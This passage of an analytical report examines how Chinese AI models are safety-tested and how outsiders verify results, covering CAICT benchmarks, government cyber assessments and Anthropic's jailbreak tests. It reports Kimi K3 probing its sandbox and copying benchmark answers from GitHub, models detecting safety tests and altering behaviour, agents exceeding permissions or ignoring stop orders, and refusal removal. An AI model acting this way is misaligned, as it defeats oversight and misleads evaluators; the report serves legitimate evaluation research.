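| Share of tested models with published results | Silent models | Tested models among them | Chance that a silent model was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 90 | 47% |
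| 50% | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 90% | 110 | 10 | 9% |

Suppose *p* is the probability, before anyone looks for results, that a model was tested, and *d* is the share of tested models whose results are published. If a search finds no results, the probability that the model was tested is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Outsiders can't tell from the SemiAnalysis count alone which row of the table applies to China. The share of releases with a published result, 3.6%, is the share that developers tested multiplied by the share of those tests that they published. Developers could have reached 3.6% by testing half of the 857 models and publishing about 7% of the results, or by testing only 4% of the models and publishing 90% of the results. A model with no published result has about a 48% chance of having been tested in the first case and less than a 1% chance in the second.

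There is some evidence that Chinese companies run content tests on their public chatbots. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that a filing includes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, and cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of 20,000 to 70,000 questions in the databases that companies use for the assessment. An accepted filing doesn't prove that a company ran every test properly, but it would be surprising if hundreds of services had got through the process without any testing. Hardly any of these reports are public, so finding no published content test for a Chinese chatbot should barely change an outsider's estimate of whether the company ran one.

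It is harder to judge whether developers run dangerous-capability tests. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and not as a research priority. If so, many of them probably do little testing that the law doesn't require. But the developer who told Colville about building a safety framework for the company's agents was describing work that no regulator had asked for. An outsider could reasonably start with a probability well below 50% that a developer has thoroughly tested for biological risk, and well above 50% that it has run some test of hacking ability. If companies seldom publish their tests, finding nothing published would lower both estimates only slightly.

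*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, states that Chinese companies do not test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and points to DeepSeek's lack of documented testing. This may be true of DeepSeek, but the missing documents are weak evidence for it unless DeepSeek normally publishes such tests.

Outsiders can learn more from a missing safety report when the company usually publishes one or has promised to. If Tencent publishes Hy4's weights without the safety report it promised, outsiders will have better reason to suspect a problem than they would with a company that never publishes such reports.

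Companies may also choose what to publish based on what they found. Suppose developers have tested 100 models, with reassuring results for 50 and worrying results for the other 50. They publish 40 of the reassuring results and 10 of the worrying ones, so 40 of the 50 unpublished results are worrying. An outsider who knew that a company had tested its model and published nothing should put the chance of a worrying result at 80%, compared with 50% for all the tested models.

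### Why a company might test and not publish

The simplest reason for publishing little is commercial secrecy. A detailed safety report can show competitors how a company trains its models and where those models are weak. A company that publishes nothing also avoids criticism of its results. Even a single figure can damage a company's reputation, as DeepSeek found when critics used its jailbreak rate against it.

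Deference to officials is another possible reason that developers publish little about their safety tests. They prepare their safety reports for the CAC, so they may see no need to write for anyone else. Publishing the tests could also be risky. A useful report on content security would have to describe the questions that the model should refuse, and a Chinese company would not want a list of several hundred ways to challenge the Party's legitimacy on its website. Official permission may also matter, as in the case of Z.AI's vulnerability ledger.

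The proposed export controls add a newer reason to withhold results. A developer that published a high score for generating malicious code or escaping from a sandbox would give the commerce ministry evidence that its model belongs in the prohibited category. A low score could help show that the model may be exported, so companies could be encouraged to publish tests that show weak abilities and withhold results for the strongest models, which outsiders most need to know about.

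A full account of how testers got a model to produce a working attack would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. This justifies withholding the method, but a company could still publish the model's name, the risk tested, the overall result and the date of the test.

Limited resources can explain both missing reports and missing tests. Several people who met the Asia Society's delegation argued that American restrictions on advanced chips leave Chinese developers with too little computing power for proper testing. They had an interest in making this argument because they wanted the restrictions lifted. It is plausible for long tests of agents, which can use a lot of computing power, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave out results it already has, since adding a table of scores to a model card takes almost no resources.

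These motives would lead companies to respond differently to a private request for their results. A company worried about competitors could share them with a large customer or a foreign testing institute under a confidentiality agreement. A company waiting for official permission would probably refuse or ask for time to consult, and one that had never run the test would have no results to share.

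## What testing bodies inside China do and publish

Besides the developers themselves, several institutes in China that work between the companies and the regulators test models, and some publish their results. The most active is CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry (MIIT). It invites companies to enter its tests, which are separate from the official tests for the filing.

### CAICT's safety benchmark

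CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. More than 30 organisations took part, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The alliance is closely tied to CAICT. According to a 2025 article on the Chinese security site 安全内参, CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general.

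The benchmark has over a million test items under three headings: red lines, data security and social ethics. Testers also use more than 20 attack methods, such as hiding instructions in a prompt, to test a model's safeguards. In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five areas: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

*Abandoned?*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, compares CAICT's benchmark with two other Chinese ones. By mid-2025, the other two had not been updated for well over a year, while CAICT was publishing results every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that handle images as well as text, but it did not publicly attribute the scores to companies.

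Ding also thought that the benchmark was shrinking, because the first round had covered subjects such as a model's "appeal for power" but the results published in May 2025 covered only hallucination. He repeated this concern in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which reports that all 15 models in one hallucination test had error rates above 10%. He corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), because he had missed a detailed set of tests on coding models. Ding is a specialist who follows CAICT and still overlooked tests of 15 models, so an ordinary reader's failure to find a test is weak evidence that none took place.

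### The tests of 15 coding models

CAICT released the coding results in July 2025 and described them in full that November. All 15 models were open-source, with nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high.

Its test set for coding models has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT built them from fragments of real open-source projects and used 13 attack methods to turn them into malicious requests. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety group Concordia AI, gives the main results:

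| Task | What CAICT measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Attempts in which a non-expert got working attack code | 32.7% |
| Writing code from a description | Outputs that could do real harm without any changes | 9.5% |
| Writing code from a description | Requests refused under advanced prompt attacks | Below 40% |
| Rewriting existing code | Malicious requests the model resisted | 53.7% |

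This comes much closer to a dangerous-capability test than anything in the national standard for launching a chatbot. But the 32.7% reflects both whether the model complied with the request and whether the code it wrote worked. A user who first retrained the model to stop refusing might succeed more often than CAICT's non-experts did.

The 9.5% is harder to interpret. If it is a share of all outputs, about one attempt in 10 produced something ready to use, but if it is a share of only the working attack code, about one in 32 did.

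The November report contained little about other severe risks. It did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because Yu had spoken publicly about their importance. CAICT gave loss of human control a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also observed that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions.

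### When CAICT names a model

CAICT sometimes names the model it tested. With Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, it found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk. Elsewhere in the November report, it said only that attacks had raised the harmful output of an unnamed Chinese reasoning model by 200%. That means the rate tripled, which could be from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

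For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models and products, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The five categories cover AI models, development platforms, applications, security tools that use AI, and infrastructure. Eligible products included coding models, smartphones with AI functions, and automated security agents. CAICT also offered an assessment of how much coding an AI system does on its own.

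A certificate is of little use to a company unless customers can see it, so this format could reveal more names than the earlier rounds did. It could also give a flattering picture, because companies can choose not to enter a model they expect to do badly. An outsider who sees no certificate can't tell whether the model failed or never took part.

CAICT also manages a set of voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed by January 2026. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were meeting the commitments, and the alliance published 43 examples of company practices, such as safety teams, methods for simulated attacks and emergency plans. The examples describe these practices rather than report test results. CAICT wrote that further testing could help ensure the disclosures were true, which suggests that nobody had yet checked them systematically.

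### Why CnAISDA doesn't test models itself

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and also advised the government, but did not appear to be set up to test advanced models independently.

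Its origins help explain this. In 2024 the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. People involved in international AI policy told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation, according to Sheehan. Chinese agencies competed to control the new body, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations, which spared it from choosing a winner. An association could also send well-known figures abroad, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, without building a laboratory.

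CnAISDA's later activities look much the same. It hosted a plenary session at the World AI Conference in July 2025, where CAICT led the launch of expanded safety commitments. A year later it organised a private discussion about evaluation and standards for critical infrastructure, described in Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). After the US–China summit of May 2026, Sheehan wrote that he still did not consider CnAISDA equivalent to the British or American institutes. He was unsure whether it had any power beyond that of its members.

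Some of those members do test models, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. A foreign official who wants to discuss test methods would probably learn more from them than from the association.

### Who tests for severe risks

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a study of roughly 100 pages. Their findings resembled those of Western developers, according to Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*.

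The laboratory also helped create PACEbench, a test of hacking ability, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its designers thought existing tests were too easy or artificial. In PACEbench, a model is given several computers but is not told which are vulnerable, and it may have to combine several attacks and get past real defences. The researchers tested seven advanced models. Some could exploit a single flaw, but they did much worse on networks of several computers, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious traffic to a website.

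PACEbench concluded that these models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That was a reasonable conclusion from its results in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Z.AI's score for exploiting browser flaws more than doubled between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alone.

Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which can show changes over time better than a single study. It launched the second version in July 2026 and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China (2026). Concordia also publishes that newsletter, so these results are self-reported.

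Another body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, tests agents in simulated operating systems and databases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports that some models exceeded their permissions or kept going when a human told them to stop, but it does not name the models. Zeng Yi belongs to the institute, so he too was citing his own organization's work.

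A paper written for a committee of the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The contributors include staff from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. This shows that the idea is acceptable in Chinese policy circles, but the paper does not represent any contributor's position or commit any of these companies to testing.

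New national standards could create a stronger duty. TC260, the standards committee, has had a working group on AI safety, WG9, since early 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. AI Safety in China reports that the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the emergency centre CNCERT, a research institute of the police ministry and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results.

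WG9 writes standards, and other bodies do the testing. Its parent committee's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, safety guardrails and ways to grade the security of AI applications. Sheehan expects WG9 to become important in how China handles the most serious risks. That will depend on whether its standards specify tests of what a model can do, and whether developers have to pass them before release.

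### The state security ministry

Most of what is publicly known about the Ministry of State Security's role in testing comes from Sheehan's brief remark about cyber vulnerabilities. He could mean that the ministry measures how well AI models can hack. He could also mean that it looks for weaknesses in AI products or other software, which would reveal little about a model's dangerous capabilities.

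Outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry tests Chinese models before release, or whether it could delay one. The ministry did not sign the Interim Measures, so the launch rules don't help answer either question. As an intelligence service, it is probably interested in models that can find software flaws, but that doesn't show that it tests them. A procurement notice, a named testing centre or a developer's account of handing over a model would be initial evidence.

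### How independent the testers are

CAICT has close ties to both the government and AI companies. It answers to a ministry that wants the AI industry to grow, and it needs companies to enter its tests. In 2024 it shared the copyright of a safety report, *大模型安全研究报告*, with Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba supplied nine of the 15 coding models that CAICT tested the following year. In its January 2026 report, CAICT also thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their support.

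These ties don't appear to have made all the results favorable. Alibaba made nine of the 15 coding models, and 11 of the 15 received a medium or high rating, so at least five of Alibaba's models must have received one. The ties may have more effect on what CAICT publishes, because anonymous ratings let it warn about the industry without embarrassing a partner.

Anonymity may also encourage companies to take part. If CAICT named every poor performer, developers could stop registering, and CAICT would then lose pre-release access to closed models. This argument is weaker for the 15 coding models, because CAICT can test open-weight models without anyone's cooperation.

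Concordia AI is further from the ministries but still has some ties to the state's experts. It wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director now leads the group that writes national safety standards. Expertise in this field is scarce, so it makes sense for people who know how to test models to help write the standards. But because of this overlap, agreement among these bodies may reflect shared authors and methods more than independent confirmation.

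Chinese regulators recognise conflicts of interest in AI ethics reviews. Under new rules, an outside centre may carry out the initial review or the additional expert review required for high-risk projects, but not both for the same project, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A similar rule for safety tests might stop an institute from advising a developer and then grading its model.

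### What a reader can learn from CAICT's coding ratings

CAICT's ratings of the 15 coding models are detailed enough to put the four questions about verification to them.

CAICT almost certainly ran a test, since it gave the number of models from each company, described the tasks and published unflattering results. CAICT's test doesn't show whether Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.AI ran their own before release.

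A reader can learn much of what the test measured from the results, which give separate success or refusal rates for writing attack code and for rewriting it. To understand why a model was rated "high" and not "medium" risk, the reader would also need the scores that separate the two ratings. Repeating the test would require the prompts and the rules for deciding whether an attack worked.

The 15 models CAICT tested were open-source, so the results most likely apply to the downloadable weights and not to the versions companies serve with their own filters. The ratings are anonymous, so readers can't tell which two models were rated high-risk.

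The test result could not have changed the original release of these models, because they were already public. CAICT may have privately told the companies which models did badly, and the companies may have improved the next versions. Outsiders could find out only if CAICT ran the same test on the later versions and published both sets of scores with the models' names.

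## What outsiders can learn by testing released models

Testers outside China can download open-weight models, just as CAICT did. In 2026 foreign governments, rival companies and small research firms tested several of them, usually naming the model. Their results are good evidence of what a released model can do, but much weaker evidence of what its developer tested before release.

### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

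The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within the standards agency NIST, published its test results for GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.AI released the model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights, ran them on their own servers, and measured what the model could do and which requests it refused.

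One of the tests was ExploitBench, on which Z.AI later reported large gains for GLM-5.3. A model starts from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and earns credit for each step towards a complete attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Across all its cyber tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

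GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on whether a request states a bad intention than on the work itself. CAISI sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the model to write attacks but state no bad motive. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 also refused none of its offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. Depending on the tasks used, a tester could therefore accurately report that GLM-5.2 refuses malicious requests or that it refuses nothing.

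GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much they would help someone.

CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, but it did not reach the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The leading models did so for about 20.

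The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the evaluation firm Irregular, similarly found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long tasks, but the model did not get as far as a proven attack in Irregular's vulnerability research runs.

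CAISI works for a government that is competing with China in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, because the institute reported that Chinese models were falling further behind while an independent index showed a steady gap. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the leading American models. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks and said the gap had narrowed since 2025. These estimates cover different models and abilities, so they don't prove that either institute is biased.

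The GLM-5.2 assessment also includes results that favour Z.AI. CAISI tried 31 public methods of hijacking an agent through the emails and documents it reads, and none worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also said that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. A tester that wanted only to discredit Chinese models could have left these findings out.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

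Anthropic has a more direct interest in the results, because it sells access to closed models that compete with Z.AI's. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and counted only complete attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

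These figures look much lower than the 54.4% that Z.AI published for GLM-5.3, but the two companies counted different things:

| Model | Tester | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | Progress towards an attack | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Progress towards an attack | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | Progress towards an attack | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Progress towards an attack | 32% |
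| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | Progress towards an attack | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Complete attacks | 50 of 410 (12%) |
| Mythos Preview | CAISI | Progress towards an attack | 57.2% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Complete attacks | 56 of 410 (14%) |

GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on both measures, so Anthropic's test supports Z.AI's claim to have nearly caught up with that model. The gap between 54% and 12% also fits Z.AI's description of GLM-5.3, reported by KrASIA, as better at finding flaws than at exploiting them fully.

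Anthropic has a commercial interest in evidence that a downloadable model is dangerous, because it supports the company's case for controlled access and government testing. But Anthropic gains nothing commercially by announcing that a cheaper rival nearly matches a model it reserves for selected organisations. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 separately in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the American frontier. Kumari reports that Anthropic considered its own findings broadly consistent with CAISI's.

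The company also tested how well GLM-5.3's refusals held up. The model refused a direct malicious request. When the researchers described the same work as legitimate, it engaged 64% of the time, and a technical manipulation raised this to 92%. The researchers also largely removed the refusals from a version of the model, and that version engaged every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one set and 2% on the other, while its general scientific ability barely changed. Other developers had published altered versions within days of the launch.

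Anthropic reported that the same techniques did not work on its own safeguarded Claude models. Part of the difference is that nobody outside Anthropic can download Claude and retrain it.

In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack on one type of computer. The work took eight hours, cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. However, the researcher had supplied information about both flaws, and a single success doesn't show how often the model would fail.

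### What happened when Frontier Security tested Kimi K3

News reports in August 2026 described the same test differently. In *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), an early version of a Bloomberg story, the Straits Times reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a British government testing environment. Other accounts described a badly configured sandbox run by the start-up Frontier Security.

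The second description is correct. A fuller version of the Bloomberg story, carried by Insurance Journal (2026), says Frontier ran the test independently, using UK AISI's free software. UK AISI said it had no part in the test and that the problem came from how Frontier had set up the software.

According to Frontier's report, quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), the sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed connections to a few sites so that software packages could be installed and updated. One of those sites was GitHub, which hosted the benchmark's answers. Kimi K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the benchmark's files and read the solution instead of solving the problem. It did not have to break through any barrier, and it did not attack anyone.

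Frontier told WIRED that it had found a leak in the sandbox and that Kimi had exploited it. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) adds that Frontier had not meant to allow internet access. UK AISI objected to the suggestion that its software was at fault. It called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and told Bloomberg that the company had offered no evidence for them. Frontier is the only source for what the model did, but its account is plausible because several Chinese developers have reported similar behaviour by their own agents.

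OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, mistakenly places the test in Britain. Ding and Anderson repeated the mistake in November, writing that Kimi K3 had broken out of a UK AISI testing environment. The confusion is understandable because UK AISI had tested Kimi K3 with CAISI in July. The assessment from that test mentions no escape. UK AISI also published an account of an incident involving GitHub in its own cyber tests, but there it had deliberately allowed internet access.

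Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, concluded that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models and is therefore "a very good hacking model". The test is weak evidence for both claims. A model needs little hacking skill to read an answer on a website the sandbox lets it visit. To show that Kimi K3 is less restrained than other models, Frontier would need to test them in the same sandbox, and the published accounts describe no such comparison. They also omit how many times Frontier ran the test and whether it had told the model not to use outside sources.

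Frontier's argument about access is stronger. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that anyone can download Kimi K3, while the American models that had recently escaped from tests were either unreleased or running with weakened safeguards. Kimi K3's behaviour therefore matters more, even if American models would have taken the same shortcut.

The episode also shows that a faulty test can easily produce a good score. If Frontier had checked only the final answers, it would have credited Kimi K3 with solving the problem. Anyone reading a high benchmark score needs to know whether the testers also checked how the model reached its answers.

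### The weights, the Chinese app and the overseas service

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any added filters and did not use Z.AI's own service. It warned that tests of the service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

This affects CAISI's comparison with American models. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on, while the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had only its trained refusals. The comparison is fair for judging what a malicious user could obtain, since the user can run GLM-5.2 without filters. But it is a poor measure of how much work each company put into safeguards, because it left out any filters Z.AI runs on its own service.

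CAISI did the opposite in its ability tests, using versions of the leading American models with the filters off so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. It left the trained refusals in place for every model. The gap between a Chinese model and an American one can therefore look smaller or larger depending on which part of the assessment a reader quotes.

In an early comparison from 2024, Nancy Yu tested four Chinese models for the newsletter ChinaTalk. She gave them seven political statements and several open questions in English and Chinese. For three of the models, she compared the version on Hugging Face with the version offered in China.

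Alibaba's Qianwen and the start-up Baichuan's model often gave different answers on Hugging Face than on Chinese platforms. On Hugging Face, for example, Qianwen called the freedom to mock political leaders a fundamental right, but on a Chinese platform it said the answer depended on the type of government. DeepSeek's answers followed the official line in both places, which suggests that its political views came mostly from training and were therefore part of the weights. But when Yu asked for an imaginary speech by Donald Trump about China, the version on DeepSeek's website refused, while the Hugging Face version wrote one.

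Yu's test was small, and Qianwen and Baichuan sometimes gave different answers when she repeated a question. The versions she compared may also have differed in size or age. All four models are now far out of date, so her results don't show how Chinese chatbots behave today. But the reasons for the differences still apply.

In its Chinese app, a company can add filters, give the model hidden instructions, and connect it to a search engine that returns only permitted pages. Its overseas service may have different filters and instructions, and the company may update one service before the other. A cloud company that hosts the weights may add filters the developer never saw.

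To find the source of a difference, a tester would need to ask all three versions the same questions many times, on the same day and in the same language. If the app uses the same model as the released weights, a consistent difference between them is probably due to what the company added. Outsiders can't be sure the models are the same if the company doesn't say which one its app uses.

The date of a test matters as much as the model version tested. For example, the July results for Kimi K3 may not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot trained with less cyber material.

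### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Neo Research, a Singapore-based company that tests AI models for safety, looked for this in mid-2026. It placed models in invented situations in which someone threatened to shut them down or change their goals, using a version of a test that Anthropic had designed. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the scores for evaluation awareness:

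| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.AI | 39% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the Chinese models' scores had risen from almost zero within a few months. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better behaviour. If that is right, tests will become harder to trust as models' reasoning improves.

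The Next Web describes the score as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and changed its answer. A model can recognise a test without changing its answer, since it may write that a story looks invented and then do what it would have done anyway. Testers usually detect recognition by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they will miss cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the test. To show that recognition changes behaviour, they would have to compare runs with and without it, or make the situation more realistic and see whether the model acts differently.

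Suppose a model detects the test in 60% of test runs, always behaves well in those runs, and misbehaves in 4% of runs overall. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 40% of runs, where the rate is 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, 10% is the better estimate of how often it will misbehave with real users. If it detected the test in 80% of runs, the same 4% result would mean a real rate of 20%. These are extreme cases, since few models would behave perfectly every time they detected a test, but they show how much a test result could understate misbehaviour in real use.

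Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, weakens some results more than others. If GLM-5.3 builds a working attack, it has that ability whether or not it suspected a test. A failure by Kimi K3 would be less clear, because it may lack the ability or may have held back, though no evidence suggests that it held back in July. Likewise, a refusal during a test is weaker evidence than a harmful answer. Tests that use invented stories are harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes the story as fiction may behave better than usual or may act out the plot.

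The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further. Its November report on Chinese models lists among its findings that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The report opens by comparing Chinese AI with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, so the committee is hardly neutral. Such hidden differences are possible, since a developer could train a model to behave differently only when its input contains a rare phrase. But this applies to models from any country, and the claim is useful to a tester only when someone specifies what to look for, because otherwise a clean test result could never count against it.

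### Reasoning backwards from a weak safeguard

An outside test can find a weak safeguard even if the developer tested the model. The developer may have run a poor test that missed the weakness, or a good test whose result managers overruled. It may also have tested the version with filters and never considered how the weights would behave alone.

Suppose developers tested 100 of 300 models well, tested 100 poorly and didn't test the other 100. Outsiders then find weak safeguards in 40 of the well-tested models, 80 of the poorly tested ones and 90 of the untested ones. Before looking at the safeguards, an outsider would have estimated a 67% chance that any given model had been tested at all. Of the 210 models with weak safeguards, 120 had been tested, so finding weak safeguards should lower that estimate only to 57%.

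Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 for hacking ability, published the scores at launch, and delayed releasing the weights on security grounds. Anthropic still found that small changes to a request could get past the model's refusals. Z.AI may have missed this, or it may have known and decided that stronger refusals were pointless in a model that anyone could retrain.

Neo Research's results also show that a worrying result from an outsider doesn't mean the developer ignored the risk. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score for evaluation awareness, although Anthropic has invested heavily in research on this kind of problem.

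Some weaknesses are better evidence than others of how a company tested its model. Neo Research found that a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Any competent test of jailbreaks would probably have included this one, so DeepSeek either didn't run such a test or knew about the weakness and released the model anyway. The second explanation is quite possible, because DeepSeek had already published a poor jailbreak result for an earlier model and said that the controls on its own service dealt with the problem.

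Good results are just as hard to trace to a company's own testing. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking methods that CAISI tried, but CAISI notes that Z.AI reported no hijacking results of its own. The company may have tested for hijacking privately, or the resistance may be a side effect of training the model to follow its user's instructions closely.

CAISI also noted in July that Z.AI had reported no cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2. In August the company published an ExploitBench score for that model to show how much GLM-5.3 had improved. Z.AI may have run the test before releasing GLM-5.2 and kept the result private, or it may have run it weeks later for the comparison. Outsiders would need a dated record from inside the company to tell which, because retesting the weights will give much the same score whatever Z.AI knew in June.

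Outsiders can learn more by testing several versions of a model. If they publish a weakness and the developer's next model no longer has it, the developer has probably taken notice. Outsiders still wouldn't know whether the developer found the problem before they did, or whether it tested the new model before or after release.

### Repeating a test on open weights

A large advantage of open-weight models for checking claims is that a downloaded copy stays the same, while a developer can suddenly change or withdraw a closed model. Two laboratories can confirm that they have identical files and compare their results directly.

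Before relying on its own set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.AI's published scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, which showed that it was running GLM-5.2 properly. The three ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, one from Z.AI and two from government assessments, all fall between 21% and 25%. This is good evidence that Z.AI reported its score honestly, and an outsider can accept it without having to trust Z.AI or the American government.

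The leading American models are harder to check in this way. CAISI measured their abilities on versions with the filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. An independent researcher who doubts the 57.2% result for Mythos Preview can't run the same test without Anthropic's cooperation.

Anyone with the weights could also settle the argument about Kimi K3's restraint. They could rebuild Frontier's sandbox with GitHub accessible, run Kimi K3 and several other models in it a hundred times each, and count how often each copied the answers. Customers of closed models could run the same test through an API, although they couldn't be sure the model would be the same next month.

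Even after downloading a model, outsiders can find it hard to repeat a test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which few universities can spare for long. Small choices also affect the score. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse on mathematics benchmarks without an instruction that Z.AI recommends for mathematics. CAISI also keeps its questions on malicious cyber requests and sensitive biology private, so that developers can't train on them and attackers can't learn from them. Outsiders can therefore only approximate those tests by writing similar questions.

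Chinese models may also become harder to check. Alibaba no longer publishes the weights of its best model, so testers have to use Alibaba's service, including any filters the company has added. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test that model but not the versions the company kept private. They would need both Moonshot's own cyber test and the version trained on unfiltered data to check how much the data filtering reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

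## Comparing China with the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

The leading American models are closed, so outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI or Anthropic publishes, and on the few outside testers each company admits, to learn how a model was tested. Far more of this information is available than in China, though much of it is just as hard to check.

### What American and British testers publish

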